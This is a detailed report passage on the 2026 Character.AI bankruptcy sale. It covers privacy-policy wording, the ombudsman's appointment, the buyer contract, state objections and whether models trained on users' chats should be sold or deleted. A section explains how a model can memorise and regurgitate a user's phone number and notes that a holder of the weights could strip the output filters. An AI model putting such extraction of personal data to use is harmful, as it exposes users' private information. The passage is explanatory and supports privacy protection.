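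A policy can also prohibit transfers by implication. Crumbs Bake Shop, a cupcake chain that went bankrupt in 2014, had told customers that it would share their information "only if" a government authority compelled it, the customer gave express permission, or a similar condition applied. The word "only" rules out sharing in any other case, including a sale to a new owner. Winston & Strawn's *Court Orders Privacy Ombudsman in Bankruptcy Case* (2014) reports that the court ordered an ombudsman at the Trustee's request.

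Character.AI's clause uses "may" where Crumbs had "only if". "We may disclose information in a sale" permits disclosure without restricting the company. If the policy as a whole listed the situations in which the company could share data and promised not to share it otherwise, a court could treat the list as complete. The company would then need the clause to cover the sale, so the meaning of "disclose" would matter. Courts often interpret an unclear standard form against the business that wrote it, which here would favour the users.

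The ambiguity therefore helps the Trustee only if the policy makes a promise elsewhere, most likely in the sentence about monetary consideration. Without such a promise, the general power to sell applies, however vague the policy is.

This result is odd because a company benefits from writing a policy that nobody can understand. It also helps explain why the Trustee described the data, the minors and the timing rather than relying only on the wording. Those three points could persuade a judge to use their discretion to appoint an ombudsman.

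### Can a character's promise be a policy?

The Trustee quoted several of the characters' promises of confidentiality. If such a promise were the company's policy, it would prohibit transferring users' data as clearly as Toysmart's policy did.

Parts of the statute fit such a promise surprisingly well. The Code refers to a policy that the debtor "discloses to an individual" in connection with offering a product or service. A character's reply goes to an individual who is using the service, and it rules out sharing.

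As with the assurances on 23andMe's website, the difficulty is the word "policy". It normally means a rule a company has adopted for its customers in general, and Character Technologies had not adopted this one.

There is also a practical problem, because the model might promise complete secrecy to one user and make an exception for emergencies with another, while most users would never ask. To find out who had received which promise, the court would have to search the chats it is trying to keep private, then apply different rules to different users within the same database.

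The replies carry more weight as evidence of what users expected, and a state could use them to argue that a sale would violate consumer protection law.

### Do earlier versions matter?

The Code refers to the policy "in effect on the date of the commencement of the case", which seems to mean that earlier versions do not affect whether an ombudsman is compulsory. The Missouri court read it that way, and Character Technologies relied on the same reading when it based its argument on the policy in force when it filed.

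The Trustee's best response is that earlier versions of the privacy policy matter to whether the judge should appoint an ombudsman even if not required to. The Missouri judge had suggested this safeguard against late changes, but it works only if somebody compares the versions. Users are unlikely to do that, and the company has no reason to volunteer a comparison that makes it look bad.

Earlier versions of the policy could also matter because they could support a claim of deception. Suppose a user joined in 2023 under a policy that promised never to transfer her chats, and the company removed the promise in 2025 without telling her clearly. The current policy might satisfy the Code, but she could still argue that the company had deceived her about her 2023 conversations. Her argument could affect the sale because, under the Missouri court's approach, complying with the privacy policy does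 not excuse violating other law.

Nobody had shown that Character.AI's earlier policies contained such a promise. The August 2025 version suggests that anyone who joined after that date had the same business-transfer clause throughout. The policies from the three years before that would show whether the company had made such a promise and later removed it.

### The hearing of 30 October

The hearing took place in Wilmington, Delaware, before Judge Brendan Shannon. He was deciding whether to approve the auction rules, not a sale, so the ombudsman request was one of several disputes in front of him.

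The states' other objections were mainly about Disney and the information that creditors would receive. The states had complained that the company's draft sale notice did not mention an injunction that would protect Disney against claims by litigants and government authorities. They also wanted a plain-language notice posted on Character.AI, which would have reached far more users than a court filing. On the day of the hearing, the company filed a new version of the sale notice that listed ten legal protections for Disney, according to *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026). One was the company's release of any claims against Disney going back to "the beginning of time".

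Shannon did not require the company to engage an ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" it to consider doing so, according to the legal news service MLex, as quoted in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. The company's lawyers confirmed the other part of the outcome in a later court filing, writing that the court had "indicated that it would overrule the Objections" and approve the auction rules once the company made certain revisions. The lawyers had an interest in presenting the hearing favourably, but they had circulated the revised order to the objectors, and only Florida continued to object to it.

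Disney kept a $700,000 break-up fee, which it would receive if another bidder beat it, and any rival bidder still had to offer at least $21.7 million. The company did make some concessions to the objectors, removing a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale and moving the main dates back by several days.

| Step | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 20 November | 24 November |
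| Auction | 23 November | 1 December |
| Sale hearing | 24 November | 3 and 4 December |

The sale hearing moved by nine days, longer than the seven days' notice the Code requires for an ombudsman. The company could evidently afford this delay, despite its argument that a much longer process would cost too much. With the hearing on 3 December, the last day to appoint an ombudsman would have been 26 November, which was Thanksgiving and two days after bids were due.

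The order also overruled the remaining objections to the bidding process "on the merits with prejudice", meaning that nobody could raise them again. It left open whether the company could sell customer data without an ombudsman, because the Code's restriction applies when a court approves a sale of PII, and there was no such sale to approve yet. If a bidder asked for the chats, the Trustee and the states could repeat their arguments at the sale hearing.

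These accounts do not make clear why Shannon encouraged the appointment of an ombudsman rather than ordering it. One likely reason is that no buyer for the data had come forward. Another is that a voluntary appointment would let him avoid deciding what "disclose" meant. The parties in the 23andMe case had spared their judge a similar decision by agreeing on an ombudsman.

The encouragement was not binding, but the company had good reason to take it seriously, because Shannon would later decide whether to approve the sale and a buyer that paid for the chats would want an order that was hard to challenge on appeal. The company had already said it might consent. The court entered the auction rules on 4 November, and by 18 November Oregon's attorney general was announcing an independent watchdog for users' data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

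## 4 to 18 November 2026: a buyer for the chats and the appointment of an ombudsman

On 30 October, when Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, nobody had publicly offered to buy the chats. By 18 November the company had signed a contract to sell them to a buyer whose owners it had not named, and the U.S. Trustee had appointed an ombudsman on the court's order. The contract conflicted from the start with the ombudsman's job of proposing protections for users, because it called for a sale order that put no duties on the buyer without the buyer's agreement.

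### The bidding order

Shannon entered the order on the auction rules on 4 November. It approved Disney as the stalking horse bidder for its licence and gave the company until 14 November to name other stalking horse bidders for everything else, including the app and the chats. Anyone could object to the company's choice until 9 p.m. on 18 November, and if nobody did, the choice would take effect without a hearing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

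Objections to the sale itself were due earlier the same day, at 4 p.m. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, parties could raise only a few new objections after the auction, such as to how the company had run it or to changes in a stalking horse bidder's contract. They could object to the winner only if it had not been a stalking horse bidder. A buyer that the company named on 14 November would therefore have an advantage over later bidders, because its opponents had only four days, including a weekend, to identify it and object.

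The company posted the notice on its blog on 5 November. The notice explained how to object, but the only buyer it could name at that point was Disney, which did not want the chats. Court filings made nine to eleven days later showed who wanted to buy the chats and on what terms.

### A contract with the price left blank

Also on 5 November, the company filed a 48-page form contract for the assets Disney was not buying. Its lawyers left blanks for the buyer's name, the price, the deposit and the list of assets. The other terms favoured the seller, as they usually do in a seller's first draft.

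Under the form, the buyer would take everything "as is", with almost no recourse if it later discovered that the company had collected some of the chats unlawfully. A contract like this normally lets the buyer withdraw if something seriously damages what it is buying, which lawyers call a material adverse effect. The form excluded statements, court filings, objections and investigations by attorneys general from that definition. The states had tried in October to warn bidders that they might sue. Under this clause, a bidder had to take that warning into account before signing, because it could not withdraw because of a new investigation.

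The form included none of the nine conditions that the states had set for a buyer in October, and a bidder who completed it would make no promises to users. The judge could still add the conditions to the sale order.

### A buyer registered the day before

On 14 November, the last day allowed, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as stalking horse bidder for everything outside the Disney deal. The buyer offered $10 million in cash and would also take over certain liabilities. If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive $350,000, or 3.5% of its offer, the same percentage as Disney's break-up fee. The figures come from *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

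The price was half what Disney was paying for a non-exclusive licence. It came to about 46 cents for each of the 21.6 million US accounts, compared with the 20 cents per customer that Disney's subsidiary paid in 2001 to have Toysmart's list destroyed. The price also covered the app, the brand and the AI models, so the chats accounted for only part of it. The auction later raised the price to over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

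Smirks and Pangs had been formed one day earlier, on 13 November, according to Delaware's company register. Its notice to the court did not identify its owners. Investors often set up a company for a single purchase to keep its debts and lawsuits away from their other businesses, so a newly formed buyer is not suspicious in itself.

The secrecy was a bigger problem, because regulators in the Toysmart and RadioShack cases had wanted a buyer with a reputation to protect, and nobody outside the deal could tell whether Smirks and Pangs had one. According to the notice, the buyer had no connection to Character Technologies apart from the contract. That offers some reassurance to creditors worried about a cheap sale to insiders, but users could not learn from it who would hold their conversations. The company later named the investment firm Octave Advisors as the backer, as Harrison Dupré (2026)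 reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

The two sides signed the contract on 16 November. Colin Adams signed for Character Technologies, and Kai McPheeters signed for the buyer as "Authorized Signatory". Smirks and Pangs owed a $1 million deposit by 18 November, and the sale had to close by the end of the year. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed version was 12 pages longer than the form and that some of the additions concerned users.

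### What the buyer would get

Suppose a woman joined Character.AI as an adult in 2023, spent a year talking to a therapist character about her divorce, and then stopped using the app without closing her account. She now wants the conversations deleted.

The list of assets in the 14 November notice included:

- the website, the apps and the brand
- users' account information and the content of their chats
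- advertising and analytics data
- records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks
- all the AI models and their weights, the numbers a model learns in training
- nine patents
- the accounts through which the company earned money from other companies' advertisements.

The buyer would also take over 55 of the company's contracts.

The woman's information could be in several of these places. Her email address is in the account data, her divorce is in the chats, and the analytics data may show how often and when she opened the app. Her words may also have influenced the models. According to Jones, the company discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data it processes may contain personal information.

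Her simplest option is to delete her account before the sale closes. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the company's terms of service, deletion "permanently removes" a user's characters, chats and messages. Users cannot easily check whether the company also erases backup copies. But the company cannot give a buyer chats it has already deleted, so deleting her account early would protect her better than anything in the contract. To do this, she has to know about the sale before it closes and still be able to log in.

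The sale included the consent and opt-out records, which is good for users. Without them, a buyer that wanted to respect users' choices could not tell who had refused advertising uses.

### Statements that lapse at closing

The signed contract contains statements by the company about privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with the state attorneys general. The form that the company had filed 11 days earlier contained none of them. The buyer or its lawyers probably asked for these statements, since a seller has little reason to volunteer statements that could turn out to be false. Their inclusion suggests that Smirks and Pangs saw the same weaknesses in the business as the states did.

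Lawyers call such statements representations. The seller describes the facts, and if the description is seriously wrong, the buyer can usually refuse to complete the purchase or demand compensation. The representations in this contract expire at closing, and Rijo writes that the company's promises on users' privacy therefore end when the sale closes.

This is accurate but makes the change sound worse for users than it is. The company made the representations to the buyer, not to its users, who probably could not have enforced them anyway. Representations also commonly lapse at closing in bankruptcy sales, because the seller will soon pay its money out to creditors, leaving nobody to sue. The lapse mainly affects the buyer, which has a strong reason to check the records while it can still withdraw.

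A statement Character.AI made to its proposed buyer could help users before the sale closes. According to Jones, the states' filings show that the company said it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it. The company qualified this with "in material respects", so the records may have gaps. But if the statement is broadly true, the company should be able to say which privacy policy covered the woman's chats from 2023. The Trustee had asked for much the same history on 27 October. The company would also find it harder to argue that it could not separate chats with valid consent from the rest.

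If the company recorded the woman's consent wrongly, the buyer could object before closing but would have no contractual claim afterwards. She could still complain to a regulator.

### No further consent

The contract requires a court order that approves the transfer of account data and chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", which include the users. With such an order, the buyer could receive the woman's chats without asking her, even if she had not opened the app for two years.

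An opt-in rule like the one Saubestre had proposed would conflict with this term. The 23andMe sale had also gone ahead without customers' consent, but 23andMe's buyer had agreed to keep the existing privacy policies. Smirks and Pangs made no such commitment in the contract.

Judge Shannon also has to be able to make the finding before he approves the transfer. If a state showed that its law required consent before a company transferred a certain kind of data, he would have to address that law first.

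The term would not stop the woman from deleting her account before or after the sale, but it would let the buyer proceed if she said nothing.

### Past chats and future duties

The contract also calls for a finding that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. Few buyers would pay much for this business without that protection.

If the therapist character promised the woman in 2023 that nobody would ever see her conversations, she would have to bring any claim for deception against the estate, not the buyer. The same would probably be true of a claim that the character had given her harmful advice.

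The shield should not cover what the buyer does later. If Smirks and Pangs published her 2023 chats in 2027, the publication would be the buyer's own act. But the buyer could argue that her complaint arose from a conversation before the sale closed. A carefully written sale order would separate the old conversations from any new use of them.

The contract did not hold the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after closing, and Oregon's attorney general made this a central complaint. The state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), describes an auction of 21 million users' conversations "with no requirement that the buyer protect them".

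This is a fair description of the contract, but other law would still apply. Some state privacy laws, including California's, give people a right to have a business delete their data. If one of those laws covered both the woman and the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, she could ask the company to delete her chats after the sale. Otherwise, she would have to rely on whatever deletion option it chose to offer.

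This gap was harder to fill because the contract also requires that the sale order impose no obligations on the buyer that it has not agreed to. Shannon could still add a condition, since a private contract cannot limit what a judge may order. But Smirks and Pangs could then argue that the company had not delivered the order it had promised, and might withdraw. For example, if the judge ordered the deletion of chats from accounts unused for two years, the woman would get what she wanted without doing anything, but only if the buyer or another bidder accepted the condition.

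### The order for an ombudsman

The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman sometime between 30 October and 18 November, when the Trustee filed a notice naming one. The public accounts do not give the exact date, the legal basis, or Shannon's reason for moving from encouraging an appointment to ordering one. Bot Mutiny, which follows the case closely, had still not seen the order on 2 December.

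The arrival of Smirks and Pangs is the most obvious explanation, because it put a sale of customer data before the judge and gave the company a reason to consent. But the court may have issued its order before the company named its buyer. The Trustee had to find a suitable person after the order, yet filed the notice only four days after the company named the buyer.

The states claimed much of the credit for the appointment. Alaska's acting attorney general announced that the court had acted "at the urging of the coalition", according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and Oregon's attorney general used almost the same words. The states had pressed for an ombudsman, but the Trustee asked for one before they did.

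It is also unclear whether the company agreed to the appointment, and the answer could affect the sale hearing. If Shannon decided that the privacy policy prohibited the transfer, the sale would have to meet the Code's stricter test. If the company consented, or the judge used his discretion, the dispute over the word "disclose" would remain open.

The order covers more than the Code's definition of PII. According to Nguyen, the ombudsman was to review any proposed sale involving:

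- user accounts
- chat data
- sensitive personal information
- AI-related assets and platform operations.

Because the order lists chat data separately, the ombudsman could examine the woman's conversations as part of the sale even if the company removed her name and argued that they were no longer PII. The models are not PII under any ordinary reading, but they would count as AI-related assets. "Platform operations" is broad enough to include age checks and the handling of deletion requests, which the states had raised in their October conditions.

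This breadth may weakly suggest that the parties negotiated the order, since they could agree on any scope they liked and an appointment made only because the Code required it could have stayed within the Code's terms. But a judge could also have chosen the wider scope without the company's agreement.

### Lucy Thomson's appointment

The Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson. Jones's list of court filings includes a notice of 18 November that names her. Oregon's announcement describes her as a data privacy expert and spells her name "Thompson". The estate would normally pay her fee.

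Oregon also called Thomson a "court-appointed monitor", which could mislead. A monitor normally watches a company over time and reports violations, but Thomson's task was only to advise the judge before a sale. If the woman's deletion request went unanswered in 2027, Thomson would have no authority to deal with it unless the sale order gave her a continuing role.

North Carolina's attorney general said the ombudsman would file reports before any assets were sold, identifying privacy problems and proposing protections, according to Bot Mutiny. Under the timetable of 4 November, Thomson had 13 days from her appointment until the auction and 15 until the first day of the sale hearing. The 15 days were about twice the Code's minimum, but they included Thanksgiving and only nine ordinary working days. In the 23andMe case, Neil Richards filed his report six weeks after the parties presented their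 agreement on an ombudsman. The Character.AI hearing later moved to 7 and 8 December, which gave Thomson a few more days.

In that time she had to examine the signed contract, the privacy policy and its earlier versions, the company's records of consent, and the question of how many children had registered as adults. The company had only a few employees left to answer her questions.

The appointment came on the last day for objecting to the sale, so no timely objection could use her findings. But bids were not due for another six days. A serious bidder would expect an independent report on the chats before the hearing, and could offer privacy terms in advance. The auction rules allowed the company to prefer a "higher or otherwise better" offer, and a bid that the ombudsman and the states were likely to accept could be better than a slightly larger one that they would oppose.

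## November 2026: objections to selling the chats and the models trained on them

On 20 November, two days after the U.S. Trustee announced Lucy Thomson's appointment, the states asked Judge Shannon to keep the most sensitive chats and the AI models trained on them out of the sale. On 24 November, he approved Smirks and Pangs as a stalking horse bidder despite the states' objection. He had not yet approved a sale, so the states could still argue about what the buyer would get.

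The models are the hardest part of the dispute because a model trained on a chat log may still be able to reproduce parts of it after Character Technologies deletes the log. The FTC has made companies destroy models, but those companies had agreed to do so in settlements. A bankruptcy judge could more easily keep the models out of the sale than order their destruction.

### What the states asked for

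The coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general and now included Florida, which had not signed the October joinder. The deadline for objecting to the company's choice of bidder had been 18 November, so the company may have given the states extra time, as it had given the Trustee in October.

The states wanted the judge to refuse the proposed sale terms, reject Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse bidder and deny its $350,000 break-up fee, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). They argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions that protect users. Jones reports that they also wanted the judge to exclude models trained on that data.

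The states' request about children also covers users who are now adults, because the states objected to selling any chats that users had "created when they were minors" (filing quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). If a user joined at 16 and is now 19, the states wanted her chats from before she turned 18 left out of the sale. The company could identify those chats by comparing their dates with her recorded birth date, provided she had entered the right one.

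Sensitive chats are harder to find, because account records don't show whether a conversation was about, for example, an eating disorder. The company would have to search the text, probably with a language model, and would miss some. It could instead leave out every conversation with a "therapist" or "physician" character, which would be quick but would miss sensitive chats with other characters, such as a cartoon hero.

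### The laws the sale might break

The states argued that bankruptcy does not free a company from laws that protect sensitive data. The Missouri court had taken much the same view in the 23andMe case. It is harder to say whether this sale would break any of those laws.

The clearest rule is a federal one that requires a company to get a parent's verified permission before sharing the personal information of a child under 13. If Character.AI never got that permission, as Kentucky alleges, it should find those children's chats hard to sell. But the rule does not protect teenagers, who probably hold most of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, and it applies to a general-audience service only if the company knows that a user is under 13.

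The states also relied on their laws against deceptive business practices, citing the statement in Character.AI's privacy policy that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". This argument may work better under state law than under the Bankruptcy Code, because the Code's test is whether the policy prohibited a transfer, while a deception case depends on whether the company misled people. A prominent promise might well mislead a user even if a clause elsewhere allowed the sale. The company's best answer is that the same policy contained both the promise and the clause.

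California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the sale would be "illegal under federal and California law". California's main privacy statute doesn't seem to justify that much confidence, because it exempts transfers in a bankruptcy when the buyer takes control of the business, and Smirks and Pangs was buying the whole app. Bonta may have had other California laws in mind.

In their final legal argument, the states told the court that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that "state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require". Companion-chatbot laws govern chatbots that people use for company, and typically require the operator to tell users they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. A buyer that ran Character.AI would have to obey those laws whatever the sale order contained. Writing them into the order would let the bankruptcy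 court enforce them too, but would do little about a buyer that closed the app and kept the data.

The states also complained that bidders knew more than the court did. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble but had not told the judge, the states or users. Sellers routinely show bidders confidential papers, but the practice creates an unusual problem here. Under the Code's stricter test, an objector has to show that a sale would break the law, and the seller may be holding the evidence the objector needs.

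### Who was behind the buyer

Smirks and Pangs had not named its owners when it signed the contract. On 19 November the company asked the court to let it keep its financial backer's name confidential. According to Hong, it argued that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. It added that it had tried to withhold only what was necessary to protect the parties.

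This was a weak reason for secrecy in a sale of intimate conversations. Rivals would learn from the name that the backer was interested in a chatbot company, but the list of assets already made the buyer's interest obvious. Without the name, nobody could check whether the backer had mishandled data or owned an advertising business that might want the chats.

The states found other problems in the contract. It allowed foreign investors whose names the buyer would share only with Character Technologies. The only employee it required the buyer to hire was the company's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that it had no ties to the buyer. An agreement to hire someone later is not necessarily an existing tie, and a buyer facing 42 attorneys general has an obvious use for a lawyer who knows the business. But if that lawyer helped choose the bidder, creditors and users could reasonably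 ask whether the job influenced the choice.

The company then disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors backed Smirks and Pangs. Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse bidder on Tuesday 24 November, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The U.S. Trustee and the ombudsman had both objected to the choice but withdrew their objections once they knew the backer's name, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella).

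The ombudsman had therefore taken a position within six days of her appointment, and it helped produce a result. She later withdrew her objection to this buyer setting the minimum bid, but she did not endorse the sale, and she still had to advise the judge on the transfer of users' data.

Identifying the buyer's backer resolves only part of the states' complaint. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, describes Smirks and Pangs as wholly owned by Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages. The states had warned that the buyer could later transfer the data to an affiliate or sell it without having to inform anyone. Venture funds buy companies to sell them later at a profit, so a second sale is more or less the plan, and the first buyer's promises protect users only if they also bind the next buyer.

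### How a model can keep a conversation

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America raised the issue of the models before the states did. In his 12 November letter to Shannon, he argued that the models incorporated users' conversations. He pointed to precedent for "algorithmic disgorgement", also called model deletion, which is an order to destroy an AI model because a company trained it on improperly obtained data. Winters also warned that data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the chats. Rijo reports that Winters cited no section of the Bankruptcy Code in the four-page letter and requested no particular order, so the judge had nothing to rule on. Winters wrote the letter two days before the company named a buyer, which may explain why it is so general.

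Training adjusts a language model's weights rather than storing the text in the model as a file that someone can open. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights capture general patterns, such as how worried people tend to phrase a question.

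Some of the patterns can be very specific. Suppose a teenager starts every new chat by typing the same two sentences, which include her name and phone number. Each repetition pushes the weights further towards those exact words. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so nobody would guess hers by luck. But if the model gives each correct digit a probability of 90% once it has the digits before it, the chance that it produces the whole number is:

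0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Someone who typed the start of her introduction ten times could expect to see the right number three or four times. The wrong answers would vary, so the repeated number would stand out.

The model could still do this even if the company deleted all her chats. Excluding minors' accounts from the sale would not prevent it either if the buyer received a model already trained on their chats.

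The models would probably retain much less of most conversations. A remark that appears once among hundreds of millions of messages has little effect on the weights, and an invented story about dragons doesn't identify anyone. Jones writes only that models may retain personal information and that people can sometimes recover it. An expert could test Character.AI's models by entering the opening lines of real chats and checking how often the models reproduce the rest. The order appointing Thomson covered "AI-related assets", so she could reasonably have recommended a test like this.

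Selling the weights also creates more risk than letting the public use the app. While the company runs a model, it can block replies that contain phone numbers and limit how many questions a person asks. A buyer with the weights can remove both safeguards and copy the model.

The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the disputed chats. How much this would cost depends on when the chats were used. Kentucky's complaint accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its model, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, a summary by the law firm FKKS. Character.AI had also begun adapting open-weight models. If the chats were used only to adapt one of those models, the owner could discard the adapted version, download the original again and lose only the later work. If the company used chats to train a model from scratch,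 it would have to start again, which it clearly could not afford.

### The FTC's orders against Everalbum and Kurbo

The states cited two cases in which the FTC required companies to destroy models. The first concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and had kept photos it said it would delete when users closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to destroy the models and algorithms it had built using biometric information from the app. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with the technology it had made from them.

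The second case is closer to Character.AI's because it involved children. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app for children. The government alleged that they had collected personal information from under-13s without properly informing parents and getting their consent. The 2022 order required the companies to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information collected from children under 13 through the programme.

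Both orders required the companies to destroy the models because of the data used to build them, regardless of whether a model could reproduce a face or a child's weight. Jones argues similarly that later changes to a Character.AI model would not take away the commercial benefit the company had gained from using the chats unlawfully.

Under this reasoning, the states don't have to prove that anything can be extracted from the models, but they do have to prove that the company collected or used the chats unlawfully. Kentucky had so far only alleged that it did.

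An order like Kurbo's would apply to a whole model even if only 1% of the chats used to train it came from children under 13. The states' request could cover even more models. Sensitive conversations are probably spread throughout the training data, so excluding every model trained on them might exclude every model that Character.AI trained on chats.

That would not necessarily close the service. A buyer could run the app on an open-weight model, using the descriptions and sample dialogue that creators wrote for their characters. The characters would behave differently, and some users would surely complain.

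### Could a bankruptcy judge order model deletion?

Jones argues that the FTC cases show how Shannon could apply the same remedy. The cases do show that regulators ask for it and that companies can carry it out. They are weaker evidence of what a judge could impose on an unwilling company, because Everalbum, WW and Kurbo all settled, and no court had to decide after a trial whether the law allowed the government to require it.

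Shannon's case also differed because Character Technologies had asked him to approve a sale, whereas the FTC had investigated those companies and accused them of breaking particular laws. To order a model destroyed as a remedy for unlawful training, he would normally need to hear evidence about whose chats the company used and what consent it had, and then find that it broke the law. A sale hearing lasting a day or two is poorly suited to deciding those questions.

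The Bankruptcy Code lets a judge issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out its provisions. The states could argue that destroying the models is appropriate if there is no lawful way to sell them. But judges generally use this power to support another provision of the Code, and none deals with models. The Code's restriction on selling PII would apply only if the court accepted that a model contains PII. The teenager's phone number might qualify as PII if she gave it to obtain the service and a test showed that the model could reproduce it, but a general style of conversation that the model learned from her would not.

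Shannon had several less drastic options. He could refuse to approve the sale of the models, or approve it only if the company first removed or retrained those built with children's chats. The company might accept such a condition to save the rest of the sale, which is roughly how Toysmart came to destroy its customer list. The contract with Smirks and Pangs would make this harder, because the buyer could withdraw if the judge imposed duties it had not accepted.

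A model excluded from the sale would stay in the bankruptcy estate rather than be deleted. A small and shrinking staff would have to keep it secure, and the company could try to sell it again later. A useful order would have to settle what happens to the excluded models, including who pays to store them and when to destroy them.

Regulators could bring their own case in another court, since a bankruptcy does not generally stop governments from enforcing the law. Kentucky was already suing for changes to the company's practices as well as money. But a sale could close before such a case was decided. If Kentucky won in 2028, the company might no longer have the models to destroy, and the buyer would argue that it had bought them free of claims against the seller. This is a good reason to settle the status of the models before the sale closes, even if the bankruptcy court is not the ideal place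 to do it.

### The European view

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed the same problem in general terms in an opinion on AI models and personal data. The board rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it contains only weights. It said a regulator should treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

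Jones notes that the board also identified deleting a model as a possible remedy when a company has used personal data unlawfully. Regulators have other options and must choose a measure proportionate to the case. The opinion guides European regulators but has no force in a Delaware court.

It could still affect the buyer. Under the opinion, a company that deploys another developer's model should appropriately assess whether that developer processed personal data unlawfully. Smirks and Pangs could not simply reply that Character Technologies had done the training. To keep serving people in the EU, it would need to examine the training records anyway, and would be better off doing so before it paid. Jones urges European authorities to examine any transfer of data or models that their law covers.

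### The argument for a pause

Jones wanted Shannon to pause the sale of the data and the models until he could establish how the company had built the models and whether anyone should be allowed to buy them. His argument rested largely on the training records the company had told its buyer it kept.

Those records make a pause more practical. An expert could use good records to identify the models trained on children's chats without rebuilding the company's history from old emails. If the records are poor, the company would struggle to show that it had permission to use the chats, and the buyer may have been given a false statement. It would be useful to know which is the case before the hearing.

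Others thought that bankruptcy was weakening privacy law in practice. Calli Schroeder of the privacy group EPIC told Bloomberg Law that it was a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", and EPIC's *AI Weekly* repeated the remark. This overstates the law, because the obligations survive and a buyer acquires new ones of its own. She is closer to the truth about deterrence, since a company that pays out its remaining money and closes has little to fear from a fine, and its managers can move to new jobs.

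Madeline Pendley, a lawyer who has worked with plaintiffs suing the gaming platform Roblox, told Giella that no child could meaningfully consent to such a sale and that users should keep their deletion rights after it. Keeping those rights would help people who learn about the sale only after it closes. Duncan had pointed out that the contract did not oblige the buyer to honour deletion requests.

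The best reason to wait is that disclosure is very hard to reverse. If the buyer copies a million children's conversations and the transfer later proves unlawful, no court can be certain that every copy has been deleted. Delaying the sale by a month would cost creditors money if the investigation finds nothing wrong, but accountants can estimate that loss.

### The argument for selling quickly

Even Jones could understand why a court would want to sell the assets before they lost value. A chatbot service loses value quickly when its users leave, and people have little reason to pay for a subscription or spend weeks building a character on a service that may close. The models also lose value as competitors release better ones.

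The delay would also cost creditors money, because their recovery depended heavily on how much of the company's remaining cash the service used before somebody bought or closed it. At the August rate of loss, five weeks would cost about $10 million, the full amount Smirks and Pangs had offered at this stage, though the smaller staff had probably reduced the losses by November. Families with unsettled claims that insurance did not cover would share in the loss.

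For users, the strongest argument for the sale is that it keeps the app open. The company had said it would wind the platform down if nobody bought it, and users would then lose characters and conversations that some of them cared about a great deal. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, its chief executive, Colin Adams, later welcomed that the platform would "continue to operate under new ownership". Adams also described the buyer as committed to the company's safety standards, but users would be safer if the sale order included those commitments.

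If the sale failed, the chats would stay with a company that was running out of money and employees, which is arguably worse than transferring them to a solvent buyer with clear legal duties. Fred Cate made this argument in the Bakers Footwear case, and it is more persuasive here because the chats are much more attractive to thieves than the data in that case.

These are good reasons to avoid an open-ended delay, but they are less convincing against a short pause to examine the training records, particularly because Disney was not buying the chats or the finished models. The states had objected separately to Disney's licence, but Shannon could have approved it and postponed the other sale without putting Disney's $20 million at risk. The time pressure came mainly from the second contract, which required Smirks and Pangs to complete its purchase by the end of the year.

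### When deletion destroys evidence

Deleting the chats would protect many users but could harm others. A mother who believes a character encouraged her son to hurt himself needs his chats to prove it. State investigators need chats to show how often characters posed as doctors or drew children into sexual exchanges. Companies in litigation must normally keep relevant evidence, which can conflict with a user's request to delete everything.

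The models may be evidence too. Kentucky alleges that the company trained them on children's disclosures and concealed it. Testing the models could help prove or disprove that, but only if they still exist.

The first widely reported lawsuit, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy, ended with a settlement and dismissal in October 2026. But Jones points out that this left open whether the boy's chats were still in the company's dataset and whether the company had used them to train its models. His family might reasonably want an answer first and then deletion.

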